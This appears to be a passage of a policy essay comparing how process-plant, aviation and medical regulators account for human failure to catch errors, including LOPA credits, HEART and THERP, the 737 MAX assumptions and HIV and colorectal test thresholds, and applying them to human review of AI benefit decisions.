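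Chambers lists three situations in which HSE would refuse to credit an operator in a LOPA:

- the operator acts through a valve or other device that belongs to another safeguard;
- the operator relies on the sensor and alarm of the ordinary control system;
- the operator has other demands on their time.

The last requirement would disqualify a great many people who oversee AI. HSE also expects a safeguard to detect the problem, decide what to do and act without help from another safeguard, and to leave records that an auditor can check. Companies often count an operator as a safeguard when the operator would only detect the hazard.

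Chambers was among the officials who assessed the LOPA studies that British fuel depots produced after the Buncefield accident of 2005, in which a petrol tank north of London overflowed and the vapour exploded. Operators at such depots calculated the space left in a tank, lined up the valves, watched the level, stopped the flow and answered the alarms. The company might therefore rely on an operator who had miscalculated the space to catch the mistake. After the accident, depots kept the operators but added an electromechanical layer of protection to back them up.

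A second person doesn't necessarily provide an independent check either. The Energy Institute describes a plant where workers loaded chemicals by hand and the procedure required two operators to check each one. In practice, one operator checked the chemical while the other filled in the form, and both signed, so each chemical was checked only once.

### Estimating how often a person fails

A company that wants to defend the usual credit, or claim more, uses human reliability analysis. Engineers began in the 1960s by treating people like any other component and trying to compile databases of their failure rates. This didn't work well, mainly because people make choices and their performance depends heavily on circumstances. The Energy Institute notes that the error probability for a simple task could rise from 0.0001 in ideal laboratory conditions to 0.1 under stress or distraction.

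The methods that followed start with a base probability for a type of task and adjust it for conditions such as time pressure, training and the design of the interface. Two from the 1970s and 1980s are still the most widely used. The Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), from the American nuclear industry, breaks a job into small steps and assigns an error probability to each. The Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART) assigns one probability to a whole task and multiplies it by a factor for each unfavourable condition. In HEART, each factor is

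(largest effect − 1) × share of that effect the analyst thinks applies + 1

The Energy Institute works through an example at a fuel terminal, where the driver of a shunting engine might move a railcar before a colleague has lifted the loading arm out of it. The driver can't see the arm and depends on a radio message. HEART gives a base probability of 0.0004 for a familiar, highly practised task. The analyst found four conditions that made an error more likely:

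| Condition | Largest effect | Share applied | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little time to detect and correct the error | 11 | 0.5 | 6 |
| Need to pass on specific knowledge without loss | 5.5 | 0.8 | 4.6 |
| Incentive to use a more dangerous procedure | 2 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Other people setting the pace | 1.06 | 0.8 | 1.048 |

The result is 0.0004 × 6 × 4.6 × 1.2 × 1.048, or about 0.014, which the Institute rounds to 1 in 100.

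The terminal had seen two such incidents in five years. It loaded trains three days a week, so even if the driver had only one chance a day to make this mistake, a probability of 0.014 would predict about 11 incidents. In its commentary, the Institute also asks why the analyst applied only half of the effect of time, since the damage is immediate and nobody could correct the error. Applying all of it raises the probability to 0.025 and the prediction to about 20. The Institute deliberately put flaws in its examples, so this isn't a fair test of HEART, but it shows how much one judgement can change the answer.

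The Institute's THERP example has a different weakness, because it leaves out a problem the analyst had already identified. An operator has to shut off a leaking condenser, which turns propane vapour into liquid, and must close the propane valves before the water valves. The analyst multiplied a starting error probability of 0.01 by five for stress, giving 0.05, but did not account for the valves having no labels. The Institute warns that analysts tend to include the conditions that have numbers in the method and leave out the others.

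### Predictions against real crews

Bell and Holroyd (2009), in *Review of human reliability assessment methods*, examined 35 methods for HSE and judged 17 of them potentially useful for major hazards. They report that an independent validation in 1997 found THERP, HEART and a third method all reasonably accurate, and that none outperformed the others. The Energy Institute, however, considers none of the publicly available methods conclusively validated.

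A later comparison used licensed nuclear operators in a full-scale control-room simulator at Halden, in Norway. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the overall results in *The International HRA Empirical Study* (2014). Thirteen teams of analysts received detailed descriptions of four accident scenarios and predicted how likely crews were to fail at particular actions. Fourteen crews then ran through the scenarios without knowing what would happen, and the staff who analysed their performance did not see the predictions.

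The estimated probabilities of failure varied widely from method to method, even though every team had the same descriptions and strict definitions of failure. For the hardest actions, some estimates were clearly too optimistic. Some analysts had ignored the work of diagnosing the problem, while others had identified what would make an action difficult but hadn't raised the probability of failure to match. No method was consistently too cautious or too optimistic, so a regulator couldn't pick one and treat its estimates as a safe upper limit.

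The comparison has its own limits. All 14 crews identified and isolated a leaking steam generator in the simple version of one scenario, but by the formula used for the benefits officer's tests, this result is compatible with a failure rate of up to 19 per cent. Nearly every method was also used by only one team, which made it hard to separate the method's quality from the team's skill. *Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study* (Liao, Forester and colleagues, 2014) describes a follow-up in the United States that examined, among other things, how far different analysts agree.

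Poor data are part of the problem. The Energy Institute says it can be hard to tell whether a base probability came from plant records, laboratory experiments, simulators or someone's judgement. After Buncefield, HSE's laboratory reviewed 15 LOPA studies and repeatedly found that analysts had copied error probabilities from published tables without showing that the figures suited the depot. The NRC has since compiled human error data to support a newer method, which should help, at least for nuclear control rooms.

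Besides objecting to the data, Adhikari, Bayley and colleagues argue in *Human Reliability Analysis* (2009) that the methods still treat people too much like components, and that managers and regulators believe in the models too much, which makes them overconfident in the probabilities. They think the analysis is probably most useful when designers use it to find and rank possible errors and then improve the system. The Energy Institute also thinks the analysis is often valuable for the understanding of the task it provides rather than for the number. This is a serious objection to using human reliability analysis to show compliance with a numerical limit, but it doesn't rule out measuring a person's miss rate directly.

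The estimates may be even worse for people who work through computer screens. ONR's *The Assurance of Human Computer Interfaces and Interactions* (2020), a consultants' report for Britain's nuclear regulator, says that companies typically base their claims about operators on methods that predate computer interfaces and can perform poorly for such work. At the time, methods that deal properly with errors of thinking were not fully developed. Until they are, the consultants would put much more weight on evidence that designers have looked for possible errors and reduced them. An AI regulator given a HEART calculation for a benefits officer would have good reason to ask for the same evidence.

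### Errors without an alarm

The 0.1 credit is for a person who responds to an alarm, which tells the operator that something is wrong and usually what to do about it. A wrong recommendation about a benefit claim appears on the same screen and in the same format as the sound ones before it, so the officer reviewing it must first notice that something is wrong.

The harder Halden scenarios come closer to this, because some of the instruments were wrong or had failed. When radiation readings were missing in the steam generator scenario, seven of the 14 crews failed at the task that all of them had managed in the simple version. In another scenario, the plant lost the water supply to its steam generators, and crews had to start emergency cooling before the generators ran dry. The procedure called for this when two of the three water levels fell below 12 per cent, but two of the gauges were faulty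 and would never read that low. Seven of the ten crews whose results the researchers could analyse started cooling too late, although still before the simulated reactor core was damaged.

Of the three crews that started in time, only one had worked out that the gauges were wrong. The other two responded to a high pressure reading that their own actions had caused. Two of the late crews suspected the gauges but kept trying to restore the water supply. In one of those crews, the supervisor disagreed with the operators who had doubts.

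Like the 0.1 figure, these failure rates of 50 and 70 per cent can't be transferred to AI. The crews were short of a member, had a competing task and were using screens unlike those at their own plant, so the faulty gauges can't account for all the failures. But the crews were also highly trained and already knew they were in an emergency, whereas a benefits officer doing routine work has no such warning. The results are good evidence that skilled people who reliably handle an announced problem may do much worse when their information is misleading.

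If the benefits office had borrowed the 0.1 credit, it would have calculated 60 uncaught errors a year, exactly its limit. But its officer misses 40 per cent of errors, so the real number is 240.

The credit might suit AI systems that flag their own doubtful outputs, but only for the flagged cases. Suppose a system flags 60 per cent of its errors, and the officer acts on 90 per cent of the flagged errors but catches only 30 per cent of the unflagged ones. The overall miss rate is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.7, or 34 per cent. Even if the officer never missed a flagged error, it would still be 28 per cent. A regulator would therefore need separate figures for flagged and unflagged errors, and should expect most misses to be among the unflagged ones.

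The rules on independence apply to AI with little change. An officer who checks a recommendation against a summary written by the same AI is like an operator whose alarm shares a gauge with the control system. If the AI misread the claimant's income, the summary will probably be wrong too, and the officer may see no conflict between the two. By HSE's standards for a LOPA, that check would earn no credit. The office could improve the check by showing the officer the original payslips.

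An AI regulator could also follow IEC 61511's approach to evidence, letting a deployer assume a modest detection rate if basic conditions were in place and requiring much stronger proof of anything better. The default rate would have to come from studies of people checking AI output, and for unflagged errors it might have to be very low. If the tolerable harm required a miss rate well below 1 per cent, process engineers would normally add an automatic safeguard or make the dangerous situation rarer, rather than ask the operator to try harder. For the benefits office, that would mean a second, independent check on the data or a more accurate AI.

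Unlike the fuel depot, the benefits office can measure the miss rate directly, provided that someone finds out which recommendations were wrong. Its officer meets about 50 wrong recommendations a month. At the depot, an alarm that sounds once in ten years would take 300 years to produce the 30 demands needed to show, even with a perfect record, that an operator fails less than 10 per cent of the time. This is largely why engineers estimate the operator's reliability instead of measuring it.

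## Aircraft certification: numerical limits for equipment, none for pilots

Aviation regulators limit how often an airliner's equipment may fail, but not how often its pilots may fail to respond correctly. A manufacturer can count on the pilots in its safety assessment and, under certain conditions, assume that they always respond correctly. Boeing assumed this about the 737 MAX, and two of the aircraft crashed within five months of each other.

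### One in a billion

The US rule on system safety, section 25.1309, and its European counterpart, CS-25.1309, require any catastrophic failure to be "extremely improbable". In practice this means about one per billion flight hours. The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), traces the figure to Concorde in the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024). British officials derived it in three steps, beginning in the 1960s:

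1. They put the probability of a severe accident, from any cause, at about 1 in a million per flight hour.
2. They estimated that 10 per cent of these accidents came from the design of the aircraft's systems, so all such failures together should cause no more than one severe accident in 10 million flight hours.
3. They assumed that an airliner had at most 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions, and divided the allowance equally among them.

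The limit for each condition is therefore

0.000001 × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 0.000000001 per flight hour

The third step gives the engineers working on the rudder their own limit, so they needn't wait for the engineers working on the fuel pumps. Without it, nobody could tell whether an aircraft met the target until someone had analysed all its systems together. Older European guidance, *AMJ 25.1309*, says the figure of 100 is assumed "arbitrarily". An aircraft with 300 such conditions, each exactly at its limit, would reach three times the overall target.

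The FAA doesn't put much weight on the number alone. It may accept a calculated three in a billion as close enough, because data on component failures are imprecise. It won't accept any calculation if experience shows that the failure can happen, and it doesn't normally allow a single failure to cause a catastrophe, however unlikely. It has kept the Concorde figures because aircraft designed under the whole set of rules have been acceptably safe. This suggests that an AI regulator's limit could be useful even if its origins are rough, provided other rules support it.

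Less serious failures may happen more often:

| Class of failure | Typical effect | Highest frequency per flight hour, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins or more work | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, or a few serious or fatal injuries | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, normally with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

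### Counting on the pilots

These limits address the tenth of accidents that the British officials attributed to systems. Yet pilots' performance and errors are significant factors in most accidents involving large aircraft, according to *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*, guidance from the European Union's aviation regulator, EASA. In its guidance, the FAA describes numerical estimates of the probability of crew error as "not currently considered feasible".

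Pilots still affect the numerical limits for equipment, because a manufacturer may put a failure in a milder class if the crew can recognise it and limit its effects. The manufacturer should first verify that the cockpit indication will always appear, and that the crew will recognise it and can reasonably be expected to act successfully and in time. Engineers, pilots and human factors specialists make this judgement, using simulator or flight tests in complex cases. If the indication is recognisable and the workload isn't excessive, the FAA lets the manufacturer treat the crew's action as satisfactorily accomplished, which means a miss rate of zero in a calculation.

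A process plant would normally assume that an operator fails one time in ten, and the difference matters a great deal. Suppose that a fault would destroy the aircraft if the pilots did nothing, but is only "major" if they respond. The manufacturer may then let it occur once in 100,000 flight hours. To keep the resulting crashes to one in a billion hours, the pilots could fail only once in 10,000 attempts:

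0.000000001 ÷ 0.00001 = 0.0001

If they failed one time in ten, this fault alone would cause a crash every million flight hours. The British officials started from that same rate for severe accidents of all kinds combined.

Under FAA guidance, manufacturers should not use crew action as a substitute for appropriate design, and should consider what happens if the crew responds late or not at all. But the guidance doesn't require them to estimate the probability of a late or missing response.

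For pilots, regulators instead try to make errors less likely and easier to correct. The FAA's *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew* (2013) added section 25.1302, which requires designs that minimise crew errors and enable crews to detect and manage those that occur. The European counterpart is CS-25.1302, and EASA accepts in its guidance that even well-trained, healthy and alert crews make errors. These rules resemble Article 14 of the AI Act more than a safety integrity level, because they govern what the equipment must allow people to do, not how often people succeed.

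Tests with pilots provide some evidence of success, but they use very few crews. Cardosi, Yahoodik and Lennertz (2024), in *Human Factors Information and Processes*, a review for the FAA, report that the tests used to set training requirements usually involve two or three crews in addition to FAA pilots. If three crews all respond correctly, the true failure rate could still be as high as 63 per cent, by the formula used for the benefits officer. The reviewers also consider simulator results a best case, and warn that the behaviour of professional test pilots poorly predicts that of ordinary pilots.

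The FAA is understandably reluctant to use a number for pilots, because a manufacturer would need about 30,000 correct pilot responses in a row to demonstrate a failure rate below 1 in 10,000. But if nobody can show that pilots are that reliable, it is odd to let a manufacturer assume they are perfect.

### The assumption behind the 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had larger engines than its predecessor, and they tended to push the nose up when the wings met the air at a steep angle. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which countered this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. MCAS acted on a high angle reading from either of two sensors, so one faulty sensor could activate it. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS moved the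 stabiliser again five seconds later.

Boeing classed an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major". The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) sets out the reasoning. Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the problem from the turning trim wheel, the changing flight path or the heavier control column, and would immediately act to relieve the force on the column. If the stabiliser kept moving, they would recognise a runaway stabiliser and follow a memorised procedure, which includes turning off the stabiliser's electric motor with two cutout switches. These assumptions were consistent with FAA rules and guidance, and Boeing used them for all its models.

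"Immediately" does not specify a number of seconds, but regulators had used three seconds for a similar problem, aircraft that are out of trim. The Joint Authorities Technical Review examined the certification of the 737 MAX, and its recommendations included reviewing the use of that figure and establishing appropriate times for pilots to recognise and react to a failure (Abbott, 2021, *FAA Human Factors and Systems Safety Activities*).

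Boeing tested its assumption in an engineering simulator by making the stabiliser move as far and as fast as MCAS would move it, and pilots assessed the hazard. They experienced the heavier column, the turning wheel and the falling nose. However, Boeing didn't simulate the faulty sensor that could cause this movement, so the test left out the fault's other effects. On the accident flights, the captain's control column also shook to warn of a stall, and the two pilots' instruments showed different speeds and altitudes.

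### Three crews with the same fault

A Lion Air crew in Indonesia was the first to encounter the problem, and landed safely. After countering several nose-down movements, the captain turned off the stabiliser motor, turned it on again, saw the problem return and turned it off for the rest of the flight. The crew then adjusted the stabiliser by hand.

The next crew flew the same aircraft on 29 October 2018. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The pilots countered each movement with the switches on the control wheel, but only partly for the last few, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

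Nine days later, the FAA ordered an addition to the flight manual that described the effects of a faulty sensor and instructed pilots to move the cutout switches to the cutout position and leave them there. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, killing all 157 people on board. The crew had discussed the switches, and the flight data suggest they used them. But the aircraft was already out of trim, and they had to keep pulling on the column to hold it level. The data suggest that about half a minute before impact, the switches were no longer in the cutout position. MCAS then pushed the nose down again.

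The crew of the Ethiopian flight might have passed a test that measured only whether they identified the problem. An overseer can notice an error and use the right control, but too late or incompletely. A definition of a miss therefore has to include a deadline and the outcome the action should achieve.

In its 2019 report, the NTSB found that the pilots on the three flights responded differently and that none responded as Boeing had assumed. It concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how multiple alerts might affect pilots. Competing alerts can use up a crew's attention and make it harder to choose the right procedure. The NTSB was working from preliminary accident reports and recognised that training, experience and system design also affect how pilots respond. Three flights are also too few to establish a miss rate, particularly when two of them came to the NTSB's notice because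 they crashed.

A numerical miss rate for pilots might still have helped. If Boeing had assumed that one crew in ten would fail to stop MCAS, and that each such failure would cause a crash, a fault occurring at the highest rate allowed for its class would have produced an estimated crash rate a thousand times the limit for catastrophic failures. But Boeing could also have found the problem without a probability, by asking what would happen if the crew didn't respond. If the plane would crash, the principle that no single failure may cause a catastrophe would have ruled out letting MCAS act on one sensor. The optimistic assumption about pilots therefore also weakened the requirements for the equipment.

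### The rules since 2020

The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It wanted manufacturers to consider all the alerts that might accompany a failure whenever they assumed that pilots would respond immediately. It also asked the FAA to develop robust methods for validating assumptions about pilots and then require their use. A 2002 study by the FAA and industry had found that no methods existed for evaluating how likely people were to make errors when operating a particular design, but the NTSB thought more rigorous methods had probably appeared since.

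Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that, like MCAS, changes an aircraft's flight path without a command from the crew, and explain how the system can fail. The flight manual must describe the system and how pilots should respond if it malfunctions. A company that knowingly breaks these rules faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

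Under the U.S. Code's *Pilot training requirements*, the Act also bars the FAA from certifying a new airliner unless the manufacturer has used realistic assumptions about how long pilots take to respond to abnormal conditions. The assumptions must rest on test data, analysis or another technical method, and reflect scientific consensus. The ban starts only once the FAA has issued regulations under a separate provision of the Act, and it isn't clear that the FAA has done so.

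A neighbouring section requires new types of airliner to have an alerting system that helps crews decide what to do first. Congress exempted designs whose manufacturers had applied for certification before 27 December 2020. It instead required approved safety enhancements for the 737 MAX. Every MAX in service must have them within three years of the FAA certifying the 737-10, the largest version.

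Cardosi and colleagues found little published data on which to base a realistic response time. Simulator studies from the early 1980s suggest allowing 8 to 11 seconds for an alert that requires immediate action: two or three to notice it, five or six to decide what to do, and one or two to start doing it. The first MCAS movement on each accident flight lasted 9 or 10 seconds, so a crew responding at that speed might have begun to act only as the movement ended. But pilots in one study responded to a collision warning in less than 2 seconds on average when an earlier alert had prepared them.

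Response times can also conceal misses. In a French simulator experiment that the review describes, an autopilot levelled the aircraft off when the pilots had been told to descend. Only 7 of the 16 pilots worked out what was happening and reduced speed, taking 18 seconds on average. A manufacturer could accurately report this average and leave out the nine who didn't solve the problem. When the cockpit showed pilots that their input conflicted with the automation, all of them responded appropriately. A law about realistic response times should therefore also require data on how many people never respond.

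The FAA revised its system safety rule and guidance in August 2024, partly to make manufacturers document failures and pilots' response times more clearly. But the FAA still considers numerical estimates of crew error infeasible, and still lets a manufacturer take full credit for the pilots' response when the conditions are met. The reviewers' findings don't support giving full credit, but they do support the FAA's position on numerical estimates, since the reviewers know of no valid method for reliably predicting how pilots will behave in actual operations.

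Manufacturers have since developed some methods of their own. *Predictive Flightcrew Human Error Analysis* (2024), from the General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA), sets out a way to identify possible crew errors and assess their severity. GAMA's *Role & Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluation & Tests*, published in December 2025, is a guide to choosing representative pilots for tests. In August 2026 the FAA was consulting on new guidance for cockpit controls such as touchscreens and speech recognition, according to AIN's *FAA Seeks Input on Updated Flightdeck Controls Draft Advisory Circular* (2026). Better controls and tests should reduce misses, but none of this work sets a limit on them.

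### Assumed miss rates in AI oversight

A safety case can assume that a human safeguard works even if nobody has quantified how often it fails. The provider of the benefits system could do as Boeing did and class a wrong recommendation as a minor problem, on the assumption that an officer will overturn it. Because the AI Act doesn't mention miss rates, this assumption would be easier to overlook. A regulator that doesn't want to set a limit could still make the provider write down the miss rate it has assumed.

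The test of the officer also has to reproduce the cause of the error, not just the error. A broken link to the tax database that produces wrong recommendations may also fill the screen with warnings about other claims. An officer who spots a planted mistake in a file with no other problems might miss the same mistake among those warnings.

Testing before approval may not be enough. Abbott reports that after the crashes, a special committee of the Department of Transportation recommended requiring operators to check whether the assumptions in an aircraft's safety assessment hold once it is in service. The benefits office could do the same with its assumed miss rate.

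## Medical tests and devices: pass marks for tests, none for user error

Regulators of medical products set numerical limits on misses, but mostly for tests and not for the people who use devices. An ordinary laboratory HIV test sold in the European Union must detect the virus in every one of at least 500 infected specimens. The maker of an infusion pump, which feeds drugs into a patient's vein, must watch nurses use it but doesn't have to show that their error rate is below a set figure.

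### HIV tests in EU law

The EU sets its limits for diagnostic tests in "common specifications", detailed rules that the Commission can adopt where harmonised standards are missing or insufficient, or where public health requires it. The AI Act gives the Commission a similar power. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1107* (2022) covers certain tests in class D, the highest risk class, including those for HIV and hepatitis. It has applied since July 2024 and updates specifications from 2002. According to the Commission, manufacturers must follow it or show that their own solution is at least as safe and performs at least as well.

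For a laboratory test that looks for HIV antibodies, the main requirements are:

| Specimens | Minimum number | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Positive for HIV-1, the commoner type | 400 | All detected |
| Positive for HIV-2 | 100 | All detected |
| Unselected blood donors | 5,000 | Specificity of at least 99.5% |

Rapid tests must detect just as many positives, but need a specificity of only 99 per cent, measured on at least 1,000 donors.

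A test can meet the "all detected" requirement and still miss some infections. Detecting all 400 HIV-1 specimens shows only that the miss rate for HIV-1 is below about 0.75 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. For HIV-2 the limit is about 3 per cent. The requirement is still hard for manufacturers to meet. A test that missed one infection in 1,000 would fail about four times in ten, because it would miss at least one of the 500 specimens.

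These calculations treat the specimens as a random sample, which they aren't. The manufacturer has to include specimens from different stages of the disease, at least 40 of subtypes other than B, and at least three of every available HIV-1 subtype. This stops manufacturers from filling the sample with easy cases, but it also means the 0.75 per cent applies to this mix of specimens and not to the patients of any real clinic. Three specimens also provide little evidence about a rare subtype, since a test could detect all three and still miss up to 63 per cent of infections with that subtype.

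The rule is less exact for the hardest cases. Early in an infection, a person may have the virus in their blood but too few antibodies for existing tests to detect. Manufacturers must try their test on at least 40 specimens from this stage, but its sensitivity on them need only "represent the state of the art". An AI regulator could similarly require officers to catch nearly every plain error, such as an income that contradicts the tax record, and judge their performance on subtle errors against that of good officers elsewhere.

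Even a test that just met the pass mark of 99.5 per cent specificity would produce about 50 false alarms for each real infection if one donor in 10,000 had HIV. The EU can accept this because a confirmatory test follows. That test must produce no false positives among at least 200 donors, and may call an infected specimen "indeterminate" but never "negative". A benefits office could also tolerate more false alarms from its officer if a colleague decided every overturned claim afresh.

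Industry objected to parts of the draft regulation because some of the required specimens are very hard to find. MedTech Dive reported that the Commission kept the disputed parts.

### Medicare's thresholds for cancer tests

In January 2021, the US Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) set minimum accuracy levels for colorectal cancer blood tests as a condition of payment. CMS runs Medicare, the public health insurance that mainly covers people aged 65 and over. It agreed to pay for any such test that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised for screening, if the test detected at least 74 per cent of cancers (its sensitivity) and gave a negative result for at least 90 per cent of people without cancer (its specificity). Both rates were measured against the results of colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks at the bowel with a camera.

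CMS's *National Coverage Analysis (NCA) Proposed Decision Memo*, which records the final decision despite its title, explains where the figures came from. CMS had direct evidence that screening with stool tests saves lives, including an American trial in which yearly testing cut colorectal cancer deaths by 32 per cent over 30 years, but it had no such evidence for blood tests. It therefore reasoned that a blood test as accurate as an accepted stool test would probably save lives too.

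The obvious comparison was with the faecal immunochemical test (FIT), which looks for blood in stool. A pooled analysis gave FIT a sensitivity of 79 per cent and a specificity of 94 per cent, and at one point the memo says that a new test must match both. But "to foster innovation", CMS then took the lowest figure for each measure from a range of estimates for two stool tests. The last column below applies the measure of discrimination used for the benefits officer:

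| | Sensitivity | Specificity | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIT, in the study CMS used | 74% | 96% | 2.4 |
| Cologuard, a stool DNA test | 92% | 90% | 2.7 |
| Medicare's minimum for blood tests, 2021 | 74% | 90% | 1.9 |

CMS wanted new tests to be at least as good as the ones it already covered, but it took its minimum detection rate from FIT and its maximum false-alarm rate from Cologuard. A blood test that only just passed would therefore raise more false alarms than FIT without detecting more cancers, and would miss many more cancers than Cologuard without raising fewer false alarms.

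CMS didn't start from a tolerable number of missed cancers, and it declined to rely on simulation models, partly because it wasn't sure they deserved the same weight as studies of patients. Ladabaum, Church and colleagues (2022) later used such a model and found that a test that just met the threshold would reduce colorectal cancer cases by 30 per cent and deaths by 48 per cent. They also pointed out that the threshold doesn't count the detection of advanced precancerous growths, although removing these can prevent cancer. A regulator setting a miss rate for people overseeing AI would likewise have to decide which errors count, for instance whether an officer should catch a badly reasoned recommendation that happens to reach the right amount.

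Many commenters objected to a fixed threshold, and some called the figures arbitrary or feared that they would stifle innovation. CMS replied that a fixed target gives manufacturers something to aim for and encourages them to compete to exceed it. Epi proColon, the only blood test with FDA approval when CMS made the rule, failed on both measures, at 72 and 81 per cent. Shield, which the FDA approved in July 2024 and Medicare covers, was the first to qualify, according to RTTNews' *Guardant Health's Shield Test Secures ADLT Status and Medicare Approval*. OncLive's *Shield Blood Test Yields High Sensitivity, Specificity for CRC Screening* (2025) reports that a newer version of its algorithm reached 84 and 90 per cent. So the threshold didn't stop innovation, though the company might have developed the test without it.

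Other commenters argued that the best test is the one that gets done. CMS agreed that uptake matters but refused to count it as part of a test's performance. The objection has some force, because a less sensitive test can find more cancers if more people take it. A blood test with a sensitivity of 74 per cent would find 52 per cent of cancers if 70 per cent of people took it, while a stool test with a sensitivity of 92 per cent would find only 46 per cent if half of them took it. An office would make a similar mistake if it counted an officer's misses only among the files the officer had opened.

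CMS also compares single estimates without accounting for their uncertainty. A test that found 37 of 50 cancers would score exactly 74 per cent, although its true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 60 to 84 per cent. The EU's minimum numbers of specimens protect better against a lucky result. People who write such rules can also confuse sensitivity and specificity. The CMS memo states that low specificity means missing people with cancer, but that is low sensitivity.

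### The 2026 change

CMS has since raised the bar. Under CMS's *NCD 210.3 Screening for Colorectal Cancer* (2026), a blood test or a stool test based on biomarkers must meet one of two pairs of figures from 8 June 2026:

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pair | 90% | 87% | 2.4 |
| Second pair | 79% | 90% | 2.1 |

Shield's newer figures meet the second pair. CMS's *National Coverage Determination 210.3* (2026) directs Medicare's contractors to pay for ColoSense, a stool RNA test. ColoSense detects 94.4 per cent of cancers and an updated Cologuard 93.9 per cent, according to Managed Healthcare Executive's *American Cancer Society adds blood and stool tests to colorectal screening guideline* (2026). FIT, at 74 and 96 per cent, would meet neither pair, but Medicare covers it under a separate provision that sets no such figures.

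The two pairs suggest how CMS weighs misses against false alarms. Suppose 50 of every 10,000 people screened have cancer. A test that just meets the first pair finds 5.5 more of these cancers than one that just meets the second, but produces about 300 more false alarms. If CMS considers both tests equally acceptable, it treats finding one more cancer as worth about 54 more false alarms, most of which would lead to a colonoscopy.

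A test with a sensitivity of 88 per cent and a specificity of 89 per cent would also fail both pairs, although its d′ of about 2.4 is as high as the first pair requires and higher than the second requires. *CMS Posts New Idea for Colorectal Screening Biomarkers* (2026), on the blog Discoveries in Health Policy, proposed a formula that would trade one measure against the other continuously, but CMS kept the two pairs. On a straight line between the pairs, a test with a sensitivity of 88 per cent would need a specificity of only about 87.5 per cent, so the test above would pass.

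The benefits officer would run into the same problem. With a sensitivity of 60 per cent and a specificity of 98 per cent, the officer fails even Medicare's old threshold, despite having a better d′ (2.3) than it requires. The officer could pass by acting on weaker suspicions, catching about 85 per cent of the errors but overturning 10 per cent of sound recommendations. Each month, the officer would catch 12 more errors and raise 76 more false alarms. That might be worthwhile, but a threshold chosen with colonoscopies in mind can't show whether it is.

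The FDA requires further research on these tests after approval, and under the new rule a test must also meet the requirements of that research for Medicare to keep paying for it. A regulator who accepted a laboratory result for human oversight could impose the same condition.

### ISO 14971: the manufacturer's own limit

Most other medical devices don't have to meet a pass mark of this kind. Their makers generally follow ISO 14971, the international standard for managing medical device risks. It requires a manufacturer to identify hazards, estimate the likelihood and severity of harm from each, and compare the result with criteria for acceptable risk. The manufacturer writes those criteria itself and must take account of the applicable regulations, the state of the art and the known concerns of the people affected. The standard doesn't set an acceptable rate of death or injury.

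A standard that covers both thermometers and pacemakers could hardly set a single numeric limit on risk. But without one, two makers of infusion pumps could adopt different limits for fatal overdoses and both comply. An assessor can challenge a limit that looks too lax, but can't cite a number in the standard. Article 9 of the AI Act leaves a provider and its regulator in much the same position, since it requires residual risk to be acceptable without defining what is acceptable.

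### Fifteen users and no pass mark

The standard IEC 62366-1 and the FDA's 2016 guidance cover user error. Both require the manufacturer to work out which mistakes could cause serious harm. The FDA calls a task critical if doing it wrongly, or not at all, could seriously harm someone. Both also require the manufacturer to then watch representative users work with the finished device in realistic conditions. Observers record errors, near misses and difficulties, and ask the participants what went wrong. The manufacturer then traces each failure to its cause and considers whether a better design would prevent it.

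The FDA recommends testing a device with at least 15 people from each distinct group of users, such as nurses and patients. It based the figure on a 2003 experiment by Laura Faulkner, who had 60 people try out software and then drew random groups from the results. Groups of five found 85 per cent of the known problems on average, but one group found only 55 per cent. Every group of 15 found at least 90 per cent. Fifteen people are therefore enough to reveal most of a design's faults, but tests of this size aren't designed to measure how often people make mistakes.

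A test with 15 users is a weak measure of the error rate. If all 15 complete a task without error, the true rate could still be as high as 18 per cent. About a fifth of such tests would miss an error that one user in ten makes, and 86 per cent would miss an error that one user in 100 makes.

The FDA doesn't ask for a maximum error rate because it considers the probability of use errors very difficult to determine. Manufacturers often can't anticipate an error until they see somebody make it. In its guidance, the FDA therefore treats the severity of the possible harm as a better guide to which errors need attention.

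A pass mark could also lead a manufacturer to stop improving a device too early. Suppose that two of 15 nurses set a pump to ten times the right dose and explain that the decimal point is hard to see. With a limit of 15 per cent, the pump would pass, and the manufacturer would have no reason to fix the fault, even though the fix would cost almost nothing. With a limit of 10 per cent, the pump would fail, but a pump with a true error rate of 5 per cent would also fail if two of the 15 nurses happened to make a mistake. The nurses' explanation is far more useful to the manufacturer than a pass or a fail.

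The weakness of this approach is that some errors will remain after the manufacturer has made all the obvious improvements, and nobody will know whether they happen once in 20 uses or once in 2,000. If the device is very dangerous when misused, that difference matters more than anything learned from the interviews.

### Is an overseer a test or a user?

Regulators treat tests and users differently for practical reasons. A factory makes thousands of nearly identical HIV tests, and a laboratory can quickly run one batch on hundreds of stored specimens. If the test fails, the regulator can keep it off the market. Nurses differ from one another, and the same nurse may do worse at the end of a night shift. A regulator can't reject the nurses, so it makes sense to concentrate on the pump.

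HIV self-tests are a partial exception. Their manufacturers must measure sensitivity with at least 200 lay people known to have HIV, and specificity with at least 400 who don't know their status, so these figures reflect users' mistakes as well as the test's own errors. At least 100 people must also interpret a range of results, including weak positives. The European Commission requires self-tests to meet the same requirements as professional tests but lists no separate pass mark for the trials with lay people, so it isn't clear how many misreadings would make a test fail.

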